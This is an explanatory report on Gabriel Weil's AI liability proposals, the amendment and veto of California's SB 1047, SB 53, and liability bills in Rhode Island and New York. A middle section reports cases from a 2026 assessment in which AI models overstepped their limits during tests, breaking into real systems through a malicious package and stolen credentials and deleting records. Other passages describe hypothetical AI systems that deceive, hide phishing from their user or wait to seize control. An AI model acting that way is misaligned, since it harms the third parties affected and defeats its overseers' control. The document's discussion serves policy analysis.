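Second, insurance would give a more cautious party a say in whether to release a model. Weil told AXRP that some companies might not respond to liability because their leaders did not believe in the danger. His example was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who doubted that AI could cause human extinction. Under Weil's proposal, Meta would have to persuade an insurer. In August he added that a company might instead persuade investors to give it enough capital to cover the risk itself.

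As Weil understood it, existing policies "tend to top out around $10 billion", which at $10 million a life would cover about 1,000 deaths. His paper had assumed that developers could insure against harms of up to $1 trillion, a hundred times as much. He suggested that the law start with a low figure and let companies prove they could buy more coverage. If a company bought a $100 billion policy, compensatory damages would address harms up to that amount, and punitive damages would address the risk of larger ones.

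The insurance proposal depends on his other reforms. Weil and Arnold (2025), responding to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group...*, argued that insurance probably will not work without liability. An insurer charges for what its customer might have to pay. If a developer that followed standard practice would owe nothing after a disaster, the insurer has little reason to demand better practice. Weil acknowledged that compulsory insurance was partly regulation. The state would have to estimate the worst harm each model could do, which is the kind of advance judgment he distrusts in other forms of regulation.

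### Would there be enough near misses?

The scheme works only if developers expect near misses to be much more common than catastrophes. Weil explained in *Noema* that if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but only 10 times that amount if there are 10. If the largest insurable amount is $10 billion, those limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion.

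The table applies this to the 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It assumes that no developer can pay more than $10 billion for a near miss, and it leaves out the much smaller compensatory damages.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Near misses expected from this system | Punitive damages needed for each | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
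| 500 | 1 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 100 | 0.2 | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 50 | 0.1 | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| 10 | 0.02 | $100 billion | $200 million |

If there are fewer than 100 near misses for each catastrophe, the award is too large to collect in full, and the developer doesn't bear the full risk. With 10 near misses, it bears only a tenth of the risk. The problem is worse for smaller labs, because the largest technology companies could pay more than $10 billion from their own funds.

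Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Some misaligned systems might act too early and get caught, as in a failed attempt to seize control of a server. A more capable system might give no warning, behaving well until it could do something that humans could not reverse. Weil accepts this, and in a comment on his February summary he also agreed that liability could give companies a strong incentive to eliminate the near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk. That is why he wanted the formula to give so much weight to elasticity.

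Weil had hoped that insurance would restrain developers who expected few near misses. But an insurer who also expects few will charge little to cover the risk, and in August he conceded that developers and their insurers might both take too much risk. If near misses turned out to be rare, he thought governments might need to approve AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

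Trout's alternative avoids the problem because developers would pay before anything went wrong, whereas Weil's punitive damages require an accident that might never happen. Developers would pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts about the chance of various disasters. The survey would include the developers and use payments designed to reward honest answers. Weil told AXRP that he generally likes taxes on harmful activities, but he doubted that anyone could assess how risky an AI system was before its release. Trout's fee requires such an assessment.

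### Would the 2026 break-ins count?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 copied a real company's user data and deleted records.

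Calling these cases near misses is an inference from Weil's criteria, not his own judgment. The Mythos 5 case seems to fit best. The harm was limited, and Anthropic concluded that the model had recklessly discounted strong evidence that its surroundings were real. The same behaviour aimed at a power grid could do far more damage. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, which a plaintiff's expert would want to present to the jury.

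The cases are weaker evidence that AI could escape human control. Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned tasks and did not try to hide what they had done. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that released models have.

Weil's elasticity test could reduce the award further. The cheapest precaution would have been to disconnect the tests from the internet, which Anthropic believes would have prevented all four incidents. Disconnecting them would help contain a more dangerous model during testing, but it would not have made the models less reckless after release. A jury might therefore award punitive damages for the risks of careless testing and much less for the risks of releasing the model.

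Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 of its test records, and it did not find the fourth until August. A company that expected to owe billions of dollars for each near miss would have a strong reason to search less thoroughly.

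## What did Weil say about the amendments, and what followed the veto?

In July 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote to California lawmakers offering to support SB 1047 if they changed it substantially. It objected to "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement", in which the state dictates safety measures and can sue a developer before any harm has occurred. Anthropic preferred deterrence, which would give developers a strong reason to adopt good safety protocols by making them liable if a catastrophe showed that their protocols were bad.

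Weil replied in his *Noema* essay, which came out between the bill's passage at the end of August and the veto on September 29. He thought the letter "substantially mischaracterizes several provisions" of the bill, though he did not say which. He broadly agreed that deterrence was better than pre-harm enforcement, and that regulators were badly placed to write detailed technical rules. But he objected to the liability terms Anthropic offered instead, which he called "deeply inadequate".

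Under those terms, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards and the shortfall materially contributed to the catastrophe. This would apply even if someone else, such as a hacker, had misused the model. Weil's first objection, which he had also made to the bill in May, was that best practices may not be good enough. He quoted Anthropic's description of AI safety as "a nascent field" whose best practices are still a matter for original research. Anthropic's terms gave a compliant lab no financial reason to hold back a dangerous model until methods improved.

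He also objected that Anthropic's proposal would impose liability only after a catastrophe, which would do little about uninsurable risks such as human extinction. Weil pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Much of the demand for pre-harm enforcement came from people worried about that risk. Weil argued that if Anthropic rejected pre-harm enforcement, it should support his own solution of awarding punitive damages after near misses. Anthropic's proposal would not have applied to his clinical trial example, because $10 million of harm is not a catastrophe.

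This second objection is hard for Anthropic to answer because it starts from a danger that the company's chief executive acknowledges. But it does not show that punitive damages would be enough, since they also depend on an accident happening first.

Weil's essay described Anthropic as opposing the bill "as currently written", but lawmakers had already adopted many of the company's suggestions by the time the essay appeared. Weil did not discuss those changes, so his criticisms apply to the terms in the July letter, not to the bill that Newsom received.

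### The August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the amended bill on August 15. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with many of the changes. Nathan Calvin explained the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

Weil appears not to have assessed the amendments point by point. In *Noema* he wrote only that the bill the legislature passed "stops short of strict liability". He said a little more in July 2025 on Nathan Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. Most of the comparison with his May criticisms is therefore inference from his arguments.

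The most important amendment for Weil's case changed the standard that developers had to meet. The bill had required "reasonable assurance" that a developer's safeguards would prevent critical harm. After August it required "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, and courts would consider factors such as the quality of the developer's protocol and how well it had investigated the risks. Weil told Labenz that the final bill was "just codifying" a duty that negligence law already imposed, and he did not think it added significant new liability.

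The reasoning in his May review implies that this change took the bill further from what he wanted. "Assurance" is about what the safeguards will achieve, while "care" is about how the developer behaved. In the example of the $600 million attack on a power grid, the Attorney General could have argued that a protocol that failed so badly had never provided assurance. Under a care standard, the developer could have responded that it had taken all the usual precautions. The practical difference might have been small, since "reasonable" qualified both standards.

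Weil explained on The Cognitive Revolution that falling below an industry standard is evidence of negligence, but meeting the standard does not prove that a company took reasonable care. He mentioned the Hand formula, under which it is unreasonable to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would avoid. If a $5 million filter would cut the chance of a $500 million attack from 3 percent to 1 percent, it would prevent $10 million of harm on average, so a developer should install it even if no competitor has. Weil acknowledged that courts seldom have such figures. The formula also doesn't help if nobody has invented the filter yet, which is the situation that worried him in May.

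A June amendment had removed the limited duty exemption and its protection for honest mistakes, so one of Weil's May complaints no longer applied by August. Some of that protection remained, because a developer who makes a reasonable mistake has usually taken reasonable care.

The amendments also restricted what the state could do before a disaster. The new version allowed civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Because the state could still seek penalties for imminent threats, the ethicist Carissa Véliz went too far when she wrote that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, in a summary that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*. In an August letter on the amended bill, Anthropic (2024) complained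 that the Attorney General could still enforce the whole bill by injunction before any harm occurred, although it considered this power much narrower than the earlier ones. Calvin noted that California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury. The bill also no longer named shutdown and deletion as remedies.

Under the April text, a lab that skipped a test required by its own protocol and released the model risked a civil penalty even if nothing went wrong. After the August amendments, it would probably have paid nothing unless the state could show an imminent threat. Weil had agreed with Anthropic that the law should rely less on pre-harm enforcement, but he wanted punitive damages for near misses to replace it, and lawmakers did not provide them. On his reasoning, the legislature had weakened one defence against uninsurable risks without replacing it.

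Two other changes drew a lot of attention but had little to do with Weil's main criticisms. Lawmakers dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and gave its most important tasks, such as updating the compute threshold and issuing safety guidance, to the state's existing Government Operations Agency. They also removed the penalty of perjury, so developers would send the Attorney General a "statement of compliance" instead of a sworn certificate. Losing a specialist agency might have made Weil's insurance proposal harder to carry out, since someone in government would have to judge how much cover each model needed. But the bill had never required insurance, and the August amendments did not change that.

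One of the amendments would have helped injured people in court. It required developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the Frontier Model Division. A victim's lawyer could then have compared what a lab had promised with what it did, though the victim would still have had to prove negligence.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

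Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the final bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reproduced in full in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Newsom gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. His first objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His second objection was that the bill took no account of how people used a model, so a large model doing basic tasks would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions or handling sensitive data.

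Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before regulating AI, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. His veto message did not mention liability.

Mowshowitz did not believe the first reason, because Newsom had warned only weeks earlier that the bill might have a chilling effect on the industry, and a bill covering more models would surely have worried him more. This is a good reason to doubt the governor's motives, but small models could still be dangerous. In May Weil had made a related complaint that training cost is a poor guide to danger, but he was discussing the size of the civil penalties.

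No direct reaction from Weil to the veto has surfaced.

### The working group and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts would help the state develop new safeguards. They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which released a draft report in March 2025. Weil and Arnold submitted comments on April 8. They thought the draft included too little about liability in general, and they doubted that insurance would work without it.

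The draft had also drawn on climate change, Weil's former field, suggesting that independent risk assessments could have given fossil fuel companies better incentives. Weil and Arnold replied that the science had been reasonably clear for decades and that this had not been nearly enough to change what the companies did. They argued that assessments could help build the case for a carbon price, but that the price itself would change the companies' behavior. They saw liability as the nearest equivalent for AI, because nobody can measure an AI system's risk well enough in advance to tax it, but it will usually be possible to trace harm to a particular system afterwards.

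They warned the group against safe harbours, which protect a company from lawsuits if it meets certain requirements. A developer that could earn this protection by publishing reports and hiring outside evaluators would have much less reason to take precautions the law did not list. Companies and their customers could still divide liability between themselves by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract to negotiate.

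Weil applied the same distinction to SB 813, a 2025 California bill backed by an organisation called Fathom. Under the bill, state-approved private bodies would certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. Weil told The Cognitive Revolution that the bill as introduced was "net negative" because the protection covered claims by people who had never used the system. The buyer of a self-driving car can choose a certifier she trusts, but a pedestrian can't, and the buyer may well prefer a car that protects its passengers at the pedestrian's expense. Weil was open to a version that protected developers only from claims by users and made uncertified developers strictly liable.

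The working group published its final report on June 17, 2025. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* found that the report's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, but that it contained no serious discussion of legal liability. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's work. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

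SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety protocols, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Transformer reported that lawmakers had removed a requirement for independent audits shortly before passage, so catching violations would depend heavily on insiders reporting them. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model with $100 million of training compute could have cost up to $10 million. But the final SB 1047 allowed penalties only if there was harm or an imminent threat, while a company can violate SB 53 just by failing to publish a required document.

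The bigger difference is in liability after a disaster. SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", according to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. In 2024 the company had asked California to replace such mandates with liability for catastrophes, and SB 53 has neither.

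Weil does not seem to have commented publicly on SB 53. In comments written before Newsom signed the bill, he and Arnold accepted that transparency makes lawsuits work better but called it inadequate by itself. Transformer, writing about the bill, similarly noted that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. A lab that broke its own policy would be easier to sue, but one that followed its policy and still caused a disaster might be harder to sue, because it could show the jury that it had complied.

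### Weil's bills in Rhode Island and New York

By early 2025, Weil was helping legislators in other states write the kind of rule California had rejected. In Rhode Island, he worked with Senator Victoria Gu on a bill that would make developers liable for some harms to people who do not use their systems. He supported the House version on February 11 in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil* (Weil, 2025). In New York, he worked with Assemblymember Alex Bores on a similar bill.

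Weil illustrated the idea with an AI agent whose user tells it to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way to make money is to steal people's identities with phishing emails, and it hides this well enough that a careful user would not notice. Under existing Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that the developer was negligent. Under the bill, they would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable no matter how careful it had been.

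Many torts depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and it is unclear whether an AI system knows or intends anything. Under Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), if a jury would infer intent from a human's behaviour, it should presume the same intent in an AI system that behaved the same way, unless the developer persuades it otherwise. The bill also bars developers from arguing that AI systems cannot have mental states. But a developer escapes strict liability if the system met the standard of care for a human doing the same job. Fault therefore still matters, but it depends on the system's conduct rather than the company's. For example, the developer would have a defence if a diagnostic system missed a tumour that a careful radiologist would also have missed.

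This is narrower than the rule Weil wanted for California, mainly because the bills create no new liability when someone misuses a model. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the public argument over liability in SB 1047 had been almost entirely about misuse. Opponents could easily ask whether a steak knife maker should pay for a stabbing, though Weil did not think SB 1047 would have done anything comparable. Objecting is much harder when a company has to pay because its system did something harmful that the user never asked for.

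By July 2025 he was also "nervous" about strict liability for misuse if much of a model's benefit went to people other than its developer and the developer could not reduce the danger without losing that benefit. He now wanted courts to compare those outside benefits with the risks, and to apply strict liability only if the risks were greater. This partly answers the objection that van der Merwe and colleagues raised in 2024. It also gives up some of the simplicity that he had presented as an advantage of strict liability, because a court would have to value the benefits of releasing a model before deciding which rule to apply.

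The carve-out would change the result in his examples. The 100 people whom an AI system deceived into joining a clinical trial could probably recover compensation under the Rhode Island bill, because a human recruiter who did the same would be liable. The grocer whose stock spoiled in the power grid attack would still have to prove negligence.

In June 2025 Weil argued against a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI laws, which could have stopped both bills. Supporters said the moratorium would avoid a patchwork of conflicting rules. Weil replied that strict liability creates little conflict, since it gives companies the same reason everywhere to make their systems safe and doesn't require them to follow separate compliance rules in each state. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

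Neither state has passed its bill. On March 18, 2025, a Rhode Island Senate committee recommended holding the Senate version for further study, as FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) shows. In July, Weil said neither bill would move forward that year. He attributed this to the ordinary difficulty of passing legislation and said the technology industry had offered only generic opposition. He hoped to find a Republican sponsor in another state, since he thought liability should appeal to people who prefer small government.

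On February 27, 2026, four Rhode Island representatives introduced a new bill on liability for AI injuries, Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026). On March 26, a committee recommended holding it for further study, according to what appears to be its entry on BillTrack50. The New York bill, New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8833* (2025), would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries if their models exceed 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. These thresholds, which match those in the final SB 1047, would leave out the small, specialised models that Newsom had said might be just as dangerous. The bill's latest action listed on BillTrack50 (2025) was in committee on January 7, 2026.
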